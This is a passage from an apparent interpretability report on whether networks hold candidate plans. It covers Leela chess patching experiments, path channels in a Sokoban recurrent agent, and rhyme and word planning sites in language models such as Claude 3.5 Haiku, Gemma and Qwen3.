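so B's score drops out. If patching 3B changed only B's score, this quantity would stay the same. If it rose, the patch would have changed A's score relative to C's, and there would be some reason to think that the network weighs A against B before its final step.

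Even if A's rise is just an arithmetic result of the fall in B's score, that fall still needs an explanation. The patch was on the square where B's follow-up would land, so the experiment still supports the claim that Leela looks ahead along B as well as A. It gives much weaker support to the claim that Leela compares the two, which the previous section required for calling something a candidate.

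The second problem is that 3B may hold a fact about the position instead of a move. Suppose that B's third move captures an undefended bishop on e5. The vector on e5 might contain the state feature "this bishop is undefended", and the network might have learned that attacking an undefended piece is usually good. On the corrupted board, a pawn defends the bishop. Patching e5 then passes the later layers the information that the bishop is defended, so B becomes less attractive and A's share rises. This would produce the result that Cruz reports even though no move is stored on e5.

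The experiments with rook heads suggest that the effect depends on which piece would land on the square, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But even "a rook on h4 would give checkmate" may be only a fact the network uses to score the first move. One could test this with a different corrupted board, on which the bishop is still undefended but the piece that would capture it can no longer move. If patching e5 from that board also lowered B's score, the vector would have to contain something about the capture, not just the bishop. Cruz acknowledges that the study can't settle whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

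Cruz's puzzles also provide little evidence about moves that Leela firmly rejects, since both first moves must start with a probability of at least 30%.

### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions in which Leela seems to compute the right move in an earlier layer but then outputs a different one. They used a method called the logit lens. To see which move would score highest after layer 12, for example, they set to zero everything that later layers would add to the running vector, kept the rescaling that those layers apply to it, and passed the result through the usual scoring step. Doing this after every layer gives a probability for each legal move at each layer.

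In one of their examples, Black can force checkmate in two moves by capturing on f1 with the queen. Five of the 41 legal moves received the following probabilities.

| Move | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 0.46% | 45.73% | 47.93% | 59.27% | 88.28% | 30.59% | 5.79% |
| Queen takes h2 | 0.51% | 23.84% | 31.01% | 25.86% | 3.29% | 3.05% | 0.18% |
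| Rook to d2 | 41.09% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.60% | 0.22% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 7.38% | 24.66% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.40% | 37.04% |

The winning move leads from layer 0 to layer 13 and reaches 88% at layer 12. Leela then plays the queen to c8, a quiet retreat that had less than 0.1% at that point. Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. When the researchers gave it the position after each legal move, the estimate was 99.8% after the capture on f1 and at most 0.3% after any other move.

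Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the correct move with a quiet one.

Each of these puzzles has a known line that Leela does not play, which the original experiments lacked. Sandmann and colleagues repeated those experiments on these puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect on the log odds of the correct first move. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered these log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the example above, it lowered the probability of the capture on f1 from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

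This is better evidence for an unchosen line than the two-branch experiment because it avoids the problem of shares. The researchers interfered with the rejected move's own continuation and measured the log odds of that move, so a change in a rival's score is a less likely explanation. The worry about tactical facts remains. The tests also cover only one line per position, and they do not show whether Leela worked out a continuation for the quiet move it played.

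The researchers suspected that a general preference for safe play overrides the solution. To test this, they took a measure of the opponent's threats from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. They computed the direction in the activations that makes Leela favour moves that reduce those threats, averaged it over ordinary positions, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. After this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, with the same change, Leela solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

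If reducing a general preference for safety restores the right sacrifice in most cases, the activations probably already contained much of what favoured it. Steering can also create a move that the network never represented, but that is a less natural explanation here because the steering direction came from unrelated positions and contained no information about any particular solution. With the same intervention, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer, so a move may be well represented without ever having the highest score.

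### Whether a readable score amounts to a candidate

The table's first column is a good reason to be cautious about reading the table as a record of Leela considering the capture on f1 and then rejecting it. At the input, before any information has passed between squares, the lens already gives the rook's move to d2 a probability of 41%. The vector for d2 can't yet contain anything about the rook, so this number seems to reflect general patterns in which pieces move where. The lens also gives each of the 41 legal moves a probability at every layer, so a readable score can't be enough to make a move a candidate.

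A high score is more informative than readability alone, but it describes a network that stops at layer 12. In the full network, the later layers take the layer 12 vectors directly as input, without first converting them into move probabilities, and may use them in ways that the scoring step does not reveal.

Playing strength suggests that the intermediate scores are meaningful. In a tournament between versions of Leela that each stopped after a different layer, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1082 after layer 10, 1356 after layer 12 and 2268 for the full network. This rise is consistent with each layer improving a single estimate, but also with the network evaluating several moves and gradually refining each evaluation.

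Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's move probabilities stay about equally spread out across the layers while the order of the moves changes. This is evidence against the simple view that Leela lists promising moves and then crosses them off, since that would concentrate the probability on fewer moves in later layers. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the top move is a queen check at layer 10, with 47%, then a rook move at layer 12, with 52%, and finally the correct knight sacrifice, with 88%. The queen check and the rook move might have been candidates, or they might have been rough guesses at the answer. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the probabilities alone, and nobody has tested whether the network worked out what would follow from either move.

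The evidence is stronger for the correct moves in forgotten puzzles, because the network also represents something about the third move, and the first move's score depends on it. I think this is fairly good evidence that the network represents the line, but weaker evidence that it treats the line as one option among several.

The final override also does not look much like a comparison between options. If the network stopped after the attention step of its last layer, it would still solve 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the only remaining step, the last layer's MLP, demotes the solution. The MLP processes each square separately, so it cannot itself compare moves to different squares, although earlier attention heads may have passed it the result of such a comparison.

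### Where squares fail as addresses

The 41 legal moves in the f1 puzzle land on only 32 different squares. The queen, the bishop and a rook can all go to c8, and at the output these moves have probabilities of 37.04%, 4.44% and 0.23%. All three scores use the same "to" vector, so the whole difference comes from the "from" vectors on the squares where the pieces now stand:

ln(p(queen to c8) / p(bishop to c8)) = (a(queen) − a(bishop)) · b(c8) = ln(37.04 / 4.44) ≈ 2.1.

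The output can therefore distinguish moves that share a target, but it is less clear how the middle layers would. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela seems to store information about moves mainly on target squares, and Cruz found negligible effects from patching the source squares. If that is right, the vector on c8 might have to hold three possible moves and which piece would make each one. A patch replaces the whole vector, so it would remove all three moves together.

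Successive moves in one line can also land on the same square. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, the opponent's reply lands where the first move did, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In their example, the vector on g6 has to represent both the knight's arrival and the pawn's capture. The effects they measured were generally strongest in these puzzles, so much of the best evidence that candidate moves are stored on squares comes from positions where two moves share a square.

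Two plans can also begin with the same move. Cruz found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are the same and either of two third moves gives checkmate. Both third-move squares support the same first-move square, so each puzzle has one candidate first move but two candidate lines. L12H12 contributed relatively little in these puzzles, so they don't show whether the network distinguishes the two continuations.

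The most awkward case for patching is a square that serves both lines in different roles. Imagine that A's third move lands on the same square as B's first move, as can happen when a player could make the same two moves in either order. Removing the information on that square should hurt A, because it spoils the continuation, and help A, because it weakens its rival. Take the earlier numbers, with A and B at 48% each, and suppose that the patch lowers both scores by 1. The odds of A become

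0.177 / (0.177 + 0.04) ≈ 0.82,

compared with 0.92 before. Its log odds fall by only about 0.12, whereas they rose by 0.88 when the patch affected B alone. A researcher who measured only A would conclude that the square hardly matters, although both lines depend on it. Cruz's requirement of four different squares rules out such positions, which makes the results easier to interpret but means that they come only from positions where the two lines' key squares do not overlap.

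## Candidate paths laid out on a grid in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an option worth comparing is usually a whole route, which can span a dozen squares, whereas two squares are enough to specify almost any chess move. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 playing area.

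The agent that researchers have studied most closely is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same shape as the board. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the board called channels. A layer updates each square using the 3 by 3 block around it and a summary of the whole board, with the same weights for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick".

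Information about a route therefore spreads across the memory at roughly one square per layer, which takes time. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agent solved 4.7 percentage points more levels when it had six extra "thinking steps" at the start, during which the board did not change. The agent learned from rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for each step, without being programmed to predict what a push will do or shown any routes.

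### Reading an arrow from each square

Bush and colleagues probed the memory of a DRC agent for two concepts. One is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square, and the other is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each has five classes: up, down, left, right and never.

The probe classifies a square using only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for it. It has one weight per number for each of the five classes, 160 in total, and predicts the class with the highest weighted sum. A larger probe that also read the eight neighbouring squares did only slightly better, although the neighbours helped a great deal when the probes read the raw board instead. So the agent seems to store each step of a route at the square where that step will happen.

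Drawing the decoded class on every square shows the agent's plan as a set of arrows. The arrows tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets, and they change while the agent computes. In one level, they first lead a box down through a short corridor to a target. This can't work because the box would block the corridor, and the agent could no longer get behind it to push it or reach another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route to the target replaces these arrows. In other levels, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes switches to a different target.

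These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make the plans easy to see, so they don't show how often the agent drops a route in ordinary play.

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" on squares of the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction on the first square of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a baseline, they added random vectors of similar size. Each figure below comes from 200 levels, all rotations and reflections of 25 originals.

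| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely from one set to another, but the trained vectors did better at every layer. This is good evidence that the agent uses what the probe reads. Because the researchers put the first step of the long route into the memory themselves, the result isn't evidence that the agent had considered that route before. The network filled in the rest, which shows that it can build the route when prompted.

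### What the arrows leave out

The probe can show only one direction per square. If a square scores 2.0 for down and 1.9 for right, the picture shows a down arrow, just as it would if right had scored −5. The second-highest score is hard to interpret because, whenever the agent went on to push the box down, training lowered the score for right, even if the agent's memory also contained a push to the right at the time.

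The labels cause a related problem because detecting a rejected push counts as an error, so training favours whatever distinguishes the eventual route from the abandoned ones. The corridor route was visible only because, for a few ticks, it looked like a route the agent would take. An alternative that the network marked as tentative from the start might never produce an arrow.

Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 probes had the same five classes. The researchers left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. This is sensible for measuring how well a probe predicts behaviour, but it excludes the steps in which alternatives are most likely to exist.

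The 2024 study defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC agent does not search in this sense. In one level, the probe first predicted one route for a box and later another, but the researchers found no evidence that the agent represented two plans at once. They also trained probes to predict the agent's estimate of its future reward from single squares, and found no sign that different plans had separate values. Because the probes were limited, these results are weak evidence that the agent does not represent competing routes.

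### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC agent (32 in each of three layers) and found that most have a simple meaning. A "box-right" channel, for example, is a map with strong values on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Twenty channels represent box pushes (3 up, 6 down, 5 left and 6 right), 10 represent the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels path channels.

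Because each channel's meaning is known, the weights between channels show how the network builds a route. The network starts by activating path channels on squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets. Some weights then copy an active value to the next square in the same direction. For example, if box-right is active on one square, these weights activate it on the square to the right, where the box will be after the push. Other weights copy values in the opposite direction, so routes also grow backwards from the targets. The weights that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

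The network writes negative values at walls and other obstacles. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, square by square, so a route that hits a wall loses its last few steps. This weakens the direction that led to the dead end, and a different direction can grow from an earlier square.

In one 20 by 20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. It goes straight, turns at one wall and runs into a second. Negative values then spread back along the route from the second wall, the straight direction weakens at the junction, and the other branch grows until it meets the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network's route went straight through that wall.

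They repeated this test on transitions from 512 levels, choosing moments when a value in a route fell by more than half in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in channels that represent pushes far in the future, and in 48.9% in channels for the next ten steps or so. Negative values therefore seem to be the main reason later parts of a route disappear, though other processes also matter for earlier parts.

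The researchers also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

Finally, they changed the channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and counted a success if any alternative action worked. Changing the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the best comparable result from the 2024 probes. The margins of error overlap, so the box channels are not clearly better to intervene on, though they are simpler to read. The improvement was larger for the agent's own steps, from 20.7% with the probes to 53.2% with the channels.

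The highest success rates, about 99%, came from eight channels that represent only the agent's next action. These channels are a poor place to look for candidates because the network has nearly finished choosing by the time they represent an action.

The clean weight patterns that the researchers present are averages over many sets, and most of the individual sets they display do not match those patterns closely. They found similar channels and extension weights in four more agents that they trained separately, but all four have the DRC design.

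### Two routes for one box

Box-down and box-right have separate channels, so both can be high on the same square, which the probe's five classes cannot represent.

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach a target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes are visible in the first step, with similar strengths for the two directions on the box's own square, but only one remains several ticks later. The channels for nearby pushes inhibit each other wherever they overlap, so the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one. When the researchers removed the weights connecting box-down and box-right, both routes stayed active.

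This is the clearest evidence so far in this report of an agent representing two incompatible options at once. The network represents both pushes before the choice, then eliminates one of them itself. The result also weakens the 2024 conclusion that the agent does not represent simultaneous plans, although it comes from a level built to have two equal routes and so does not show how common simultaneous plans are.

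A smaller grid shows how the readouts differ. Squares P and Q are next to each other in the top row. Below them are R, S and T, with R under P and S under Q. The box is on P, the target is on T, and there is enough free floor around them for the player to make every push. One route is P down, R right, S right. The other is P right, Q down, S right. Suppose that the channels have these invented values partway through planning:

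| Square | Box-down | Box-right |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.6 |
| S | 0 | 0.8 |

Following every active direction from P gives two complete routes, which use different directions on P and the same direction on S. A readout that shows only the strongest direction on each square would draw down on P and Q, and right on R and S. This looks like one complete route with a stray arrow on Q. That arrow is the middle of the second route, but a researcher might call it a mistake in the plan. Bush and colleagues suspect something similar, since many of the errors in their decoded plans look like routes that the agent considered on the way to its final plan.

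Now suppose that at each update the two directions on P strengthen themselves and weaken each other:

new down = 1.5 × down − right

new right = 1.5 × right − down

with any negative result set to zero. Starting from 0.6 and 0.5, the values become 0.4 and 0.15, then 0.45 and 0. A small initial advantage is enough to eliminate the push to the right within two updates. If we delete the subtracted terms, both values grow and neither route disappears, as in the experiment. The real network's update is more complicated, but the principle is the same.

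The shared square S would be a bad place to intervene. Setting its box-right value to zero breaks both routes, so the result couldn't show whether there had been one or two.

Two active directions on one square can belong to the same plan rather than to rival routes. For example, one box may have to cross the square going right, and later another box may have to cross it going down. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent keeps the later push in separate long-term channels, which the inhibition does not affect, and copies it into the short-term channels once the first push is over. To tell such pushes from rivals, a researcher has to check whether the agent could carry out both, or whether strengthening one suppresses the other.

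It also matters that both directions are active at the same moment, because a picture that combines arrows from many steps can show two routes that were never active together.

### When fragments make one plan

The network builds routes in pieces, so a researcher has to decide which pieces belong together before counting candidates. Routes for different boxes usually form one plan, because the agent has to move all the boxes. Bush and colleagues found that the agent extends several of these routes in parallel, but this does not mean it is comparing several plans.

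A piece of a path that grows backwards from a target is harder to classify, because it isn't a route for any particular box until it meets a piece coming from a box. I would call it part of a plan only after the two connect. Before that, it is closer to a fact about the level, namely that a box on one of its squares could reach the target.

Two routes that lead the same box in different directions are two candidates. But counting complete routes can be misleading. Suppose S leads to a second fork like the one at P, after which the two branches join again. The channels now support 2 × 2 = 4 complete routes, and with a third fork they would support eight. Yet each fork adds only a few active values, and the channels don't record which first half goes with which second half. This is a form of the binding problem, although it may matter little here, because what a box can do next usually depends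 on where it is and not on how it got there. Exceptions include narrow passages, where the player's position after a push, on the square the box has just left, can determine which push is possible next. It seems more accurate to say that the network has two candidate pushes at each fork than that it has eight candidate plans.

Two boxes heading for one target are a harder case. Each route works by itself, but the target can hold only one box. The arrows could represent two rival assignments, or one plan with a mistake in it. If the network resolves the conflict using information about both boxes, it makes sense to call the routes rivals. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the box that changes its route is the one that has another target available, which suggests that the network used information about both. The agent doesn't always resolve the conflict, and in one level from the 2024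 study it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

Interventions can also show which steps belong together. If changing the first step of a route changes the later steps to match, the network treats them as connected. In Bush and colleagues' experiment, the rest of the long route did follow, although they also had to suppress the short one. The 2024 study changed the memory only on the square where the box, target or agent currently was. When the researchers stopped intervening to promote a worse plan, the agent usually returned to a better one. They suggest that the other squares still contained information that contradicted the change.

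### Routes that appear after another route fails

A second route that appears only after the first has failed may never have competed with it. In the 20 by 20 level, the weights activated both directions at the junction, but the direction that required a turn was weaker, and the inhibition suppressed it. The remaining squares of the eventual route became active only after the first branch had failed, so the competition at the junction was between two directions rather than two complete routes.

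The second route can still count as a candidate, because a system can search without storing all its alternatives at once. Both routes are candidates if the same process could have built either one and would have rejected either one if it had failed. The negative values seem to work this way, since the same weights carry them back along any route that hits a wall. But this shows only that the network rejects impossible routes, not that it prefers the better of two possible ones.

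Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes for one box into the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The agent finished both and chose the longer one, which arrived with a stronger value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. The agent normally prefers short routes, apparently because they connect sooner rather than because it compares their lengths.

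The researchers conclude that the agent is a learned optimizer of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described, and that its path channels act as a learned measure of value. I am more convinced that the network selects between routes than that the channels measure value. A route's strength affects whether the network chooses it, but that strength depends partly on how quickly and directly the network happened to build the route, so I doubt it is an explicitly represented objective.

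The agent can also change its route without comparing candidates. Bush and colleagues blocked the planned route with a new wall partway through some episodes, and a new route formed over the following steps. That route may not have existed in any form before the wall appeared. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the arrows switched to it in three of their five examples but not in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for others. If so, rival routes would be most common early in an episode and rare once every box has a path to a target.

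A route can also vanish without the network having rejected it. On boards much larger than those in training, values fade as a route gets longer, so the far end can disappear even when no obstacle blocks it. The original agent solved a series of zigzag levels only up to 15 by 15 squares, but it solved them up to 25 by 25 when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2.

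## Candidate words stored at token positions in language models

The Sokoban agent stores each push on the square where the push will happen. A language model has no such place for a word it hasn't written yet, because it produces text one token at a time, and a token gets a position, with its own residual stream, only when it joins the text. If the model represents a word that will come eight tokens later, it has to do so at the position of a token already in the text.

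Attention lets each position read from earlier positions but not later ones. The model computes the vectors at each position once, so information stored early can be reused at every later position. Training adjusts the network to predict every token well, so it favours storing information at an early position when that helps predict later tokens.

A language model sometimes has to account for a later word before writing it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". Rhyme creates the same problem over a longer distance. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense. If a model ignored the rhyme until the last word, there might be no word that did both.

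A planning site is a token position where the vectors hold information about a later word and, through that information, affect what the model writes. These vectors do not change as the text grows, so a word the model planned and then abandoned would still be readable there. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, overwrites its memory when it changes its route.

Claims about planning sites vary in strength. A site might hold only a rhyme family, such as the sound shared by "light", "night" and "sight". It might instead hold one particular word, or several words that compete for the same place in the line. Only in the last case would the model have candidates to choose among.

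### The carrot couplet

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected improvisation, with the rhyme and the meaning of the line combining to produce "rabbit" only at the last word.

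To look inside the model, they trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. In its basic form, it takes the input h of one MLP and computes

z = f(W₁h + b₁),  m = W₂z + b₂,

where f is a simple nonlinear function and m approximates the MLP's output. Training keeps most entries of z at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Lindsey and colleagues used a version that spans several layers and has 30 million features. They then traced which features promote which others on the way to a given output word.

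Such a trace describes the imitation, so they tested the trace's predictions by intervening in the real model. They report that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try and that their published examples are successes.

In the couplet, the important features were active on the newline token between the two lines. Before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features promoted features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit".

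When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The words before it also changed. Maar and colleagues report that the model could then write "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to an animal. A reason for this appears in the trace for the word "like", where the "rabbit" features on the newline promote features that are active before phrases such as "like a". The planned word therefore helps produce the comparison that leads up to it.

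The researchers also tried the intervention at one token after another, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. The intervention affected the last word only when applied at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so there was nothing to suppress at other positions. The more informative result is that adding "green" at those positions also had no effect.

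Finally, they added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green", which does not rhyme. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words and that the model may not always plan.

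### When a word feature is a plan

The "green" feature also fires on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it isn't specific to planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found the same in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The features that carry a planned word seem to represent that word whether or not the model is planning. In Spanish prompts, the features for a planned noun also fire on the English word, although the model needs the noun's Spanish gender to choose between "el" and "la".

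The same "green" feature can be a plan or a state feature, depending on where it is active and how the model uses it. On the newline, it is a plan because "green" has not occurred yet and the model uses the feature at later positions to write towards that word. On the token "green" in "the grass is green", it is a state feature because it describes text that is already there.

The position where a word is active doesn't by itself show that the model plans to write it, because the word can also be active as part of the topic. A line about a carrot might activate "rabbit" without any such plan. Suppressing a topic could also change the rest of the line, so the switch away from the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. The injections are better evidence of planning, because the added word usually came at the end of the line, where the rhyme is due, while a topic could appear anywhere.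 "Habit" is also harder to explain as a topic, since its main connection to the first line is its sound. Still, one of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues show after adding "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent some of the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it plans both forward and backward for a word more than one token away. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. Backward planning would require the model to choose "is" because it leads to "Austin", but the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

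### Evidence for a rhyme family

Maar and colleagues tested steering on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families with 105 first lines each, 85 to compute steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from -ing to -ight, for instance, they multiplied the difference between the average activations for the two endings by 1.5 and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Google's Gemma-2-9B normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

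Steering on the last word of the first line worked in all the models. In all but those weakest at rhyming, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymes correctly. Steering also changed the earlier words of the second line so that they led towards the new rhyme. When the researchers deleted the first line and the final word and had the model supply a new final word, it chose one from the new rhyme family about as often as it recovered the original rhyme family from lines written without steering.

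These results are weaker evidence of a stored plan than they may seem. The first line ends in "wing", and the vector at that position has to record how "wing" sounds, which is a state feature. Steering there may just make the later layers process the first line as if it ended in a word like "light". The model could then attend to that sound later, without having stored anything about how its own line would end.

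A newline has no sound, so it provides a better test. Steering on the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that fires on words rhyming with "night". It also fires on the newline after a first line that ends in such a word, but not on the newline after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not fire on the newline after the first line, which fits the failure of newline steering in that model.

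Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a newline contains with what the model uses. They trained linear probes on the vector at the newline to predict the last word of the line the model was about to write. In the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, these probes did clearly better than probes on the next token. This ability to see ahead did not extend to ordinary text, where a probe for the word eight tokens later did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

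They then used activation patching, replacing the vectors at one token in every layer with vectors from a line that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They counted how often the model's own line rhymed with the new word. Each percentage below comes from five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions per pair.

| Model | Patch on the first line's last word | Patch on the newline |
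|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. When Ma and Rui patched one of its 62 layers at a time, patches on the last word stopped working at around layer 30, while patches on the newline began to work and reached a success rate of 63% at layer 33. At that layer, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs, so the exact figure means little, but the shift from the last word to the newline was consistent.

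Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of this shift. Ma and Rui ran the model with only the last word's vector replaced, saved these heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into a normal run. The new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the rate from replacing the whole vector at the newline. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

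In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the newline contains information about the rhyme that the model hardly uses. Ma and Rui suggest that a newline may pick up this information simply because it attends to the rhyme word. A probe alone would have wrongly identified the newline as a planning site in both models.

The result for Gemma-3-27B is more convincing because Maar and colleagues reached it by a different method, but it still concerns only sound. The five heads read from the last word of the first line, so they may only copy its sound to another position. Ma and Rui also counted any word with the right rhyme as a success. The newline could therefore hold the instruction "end in -ight", or just the fact that the last line ended in "-ight", without the model having chosen a particular word.

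Hanna and Ameisen's work on couplets supports this possibility. They gave Qwen3 models 985 first lines, and the larger models rhymed more than half the time. The models tracked which sound was needed and when the line was about to end. They often identified a rhyme before reaching it, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' finding that earlier words lead towards the rhyme in every model, including Qwen3. Both findings could be right if these models keep the sound available throughout the line and choose a word only in the last few tokens.

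### Evidence for one particular word

Steering between "light" and "night" is a more specific test than steering between rhyme families, because the two words rhyme. Subtracting one word's average activations from the other's removes most of what the averages share and leaves what distinguishes the words. Maar and colleagues steered this way at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". This changed the chance of a given last word by at most 20 percent in Gemma-2-9B and 50 percent in Gemma-3-27B, less than steering between rhyme families did. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. But the steering vectors came from only a handful of prompts, so poor vectors could also explain the weak effect.

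A probe can predict the exact word even if the model hasn't chosen it. For example, after first lines ending in "fright", a model might end its own line with "night" half the time, "light" 30% of the time and "sight" 20% of the time. If the newline recorded only the sound, a probe that always predicted "night" would still be right half the time, and its top three predictions could always include the right word. Ma and Rui's probes were often scored on their top five predictions, so they could have succeeded even if the newline held only a rhyme family.

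The evidence for a particular word is stronger over short distances. Hanna and Ameisen tested prompts like the one about financial records on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. They found features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", on the last token of the prompt. Setting these features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made it better in cases where it had failed. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

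The "accountant" feature might have had this effect only because its direction resembles the one that outputs "an". To check, the researchers multiplied the planning features again but held all other features constant, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The benefit largely disappeared, and the change hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features, especially those that output "a" or "an". This is good evidence that the model represents a particular word and uses it to choose the word before it, though the distance is only two tokens.

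Maar and colleagues found something similar with an arithmetic problem. They asked Gemma-3-27B, "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and had it complete an answer that began "Now there". The model normally continued with "are 3". When the researchers steered it at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The steering vector must have carried something about the number as well as the verb, because when the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1".

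Before calling a position a planning site, researchers should also check how far it is from the planned word. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tested two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using public transcoders. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth, missing only its last word, read "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words rhyming with "about" and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.457, but only when the intervention was at the prompt's final token. In 70% of 136 such tests on Gemma-2-2B, the largest effect was at that token.

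The first version of the study, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of Lindsey and colleagues' planning site. A July revision withdrew part of that claim after further experiments showed that intervening on the newline has no effect in these models. Jacopin now calls the final token a "commitment site". The missing word comes directly after that token, so this is neither forward nor backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense. The 70% figure measures something different from the 70% in the Claude experiment, which was the share of cases in which the model ended its line with the added word.

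### Evidence for rival words

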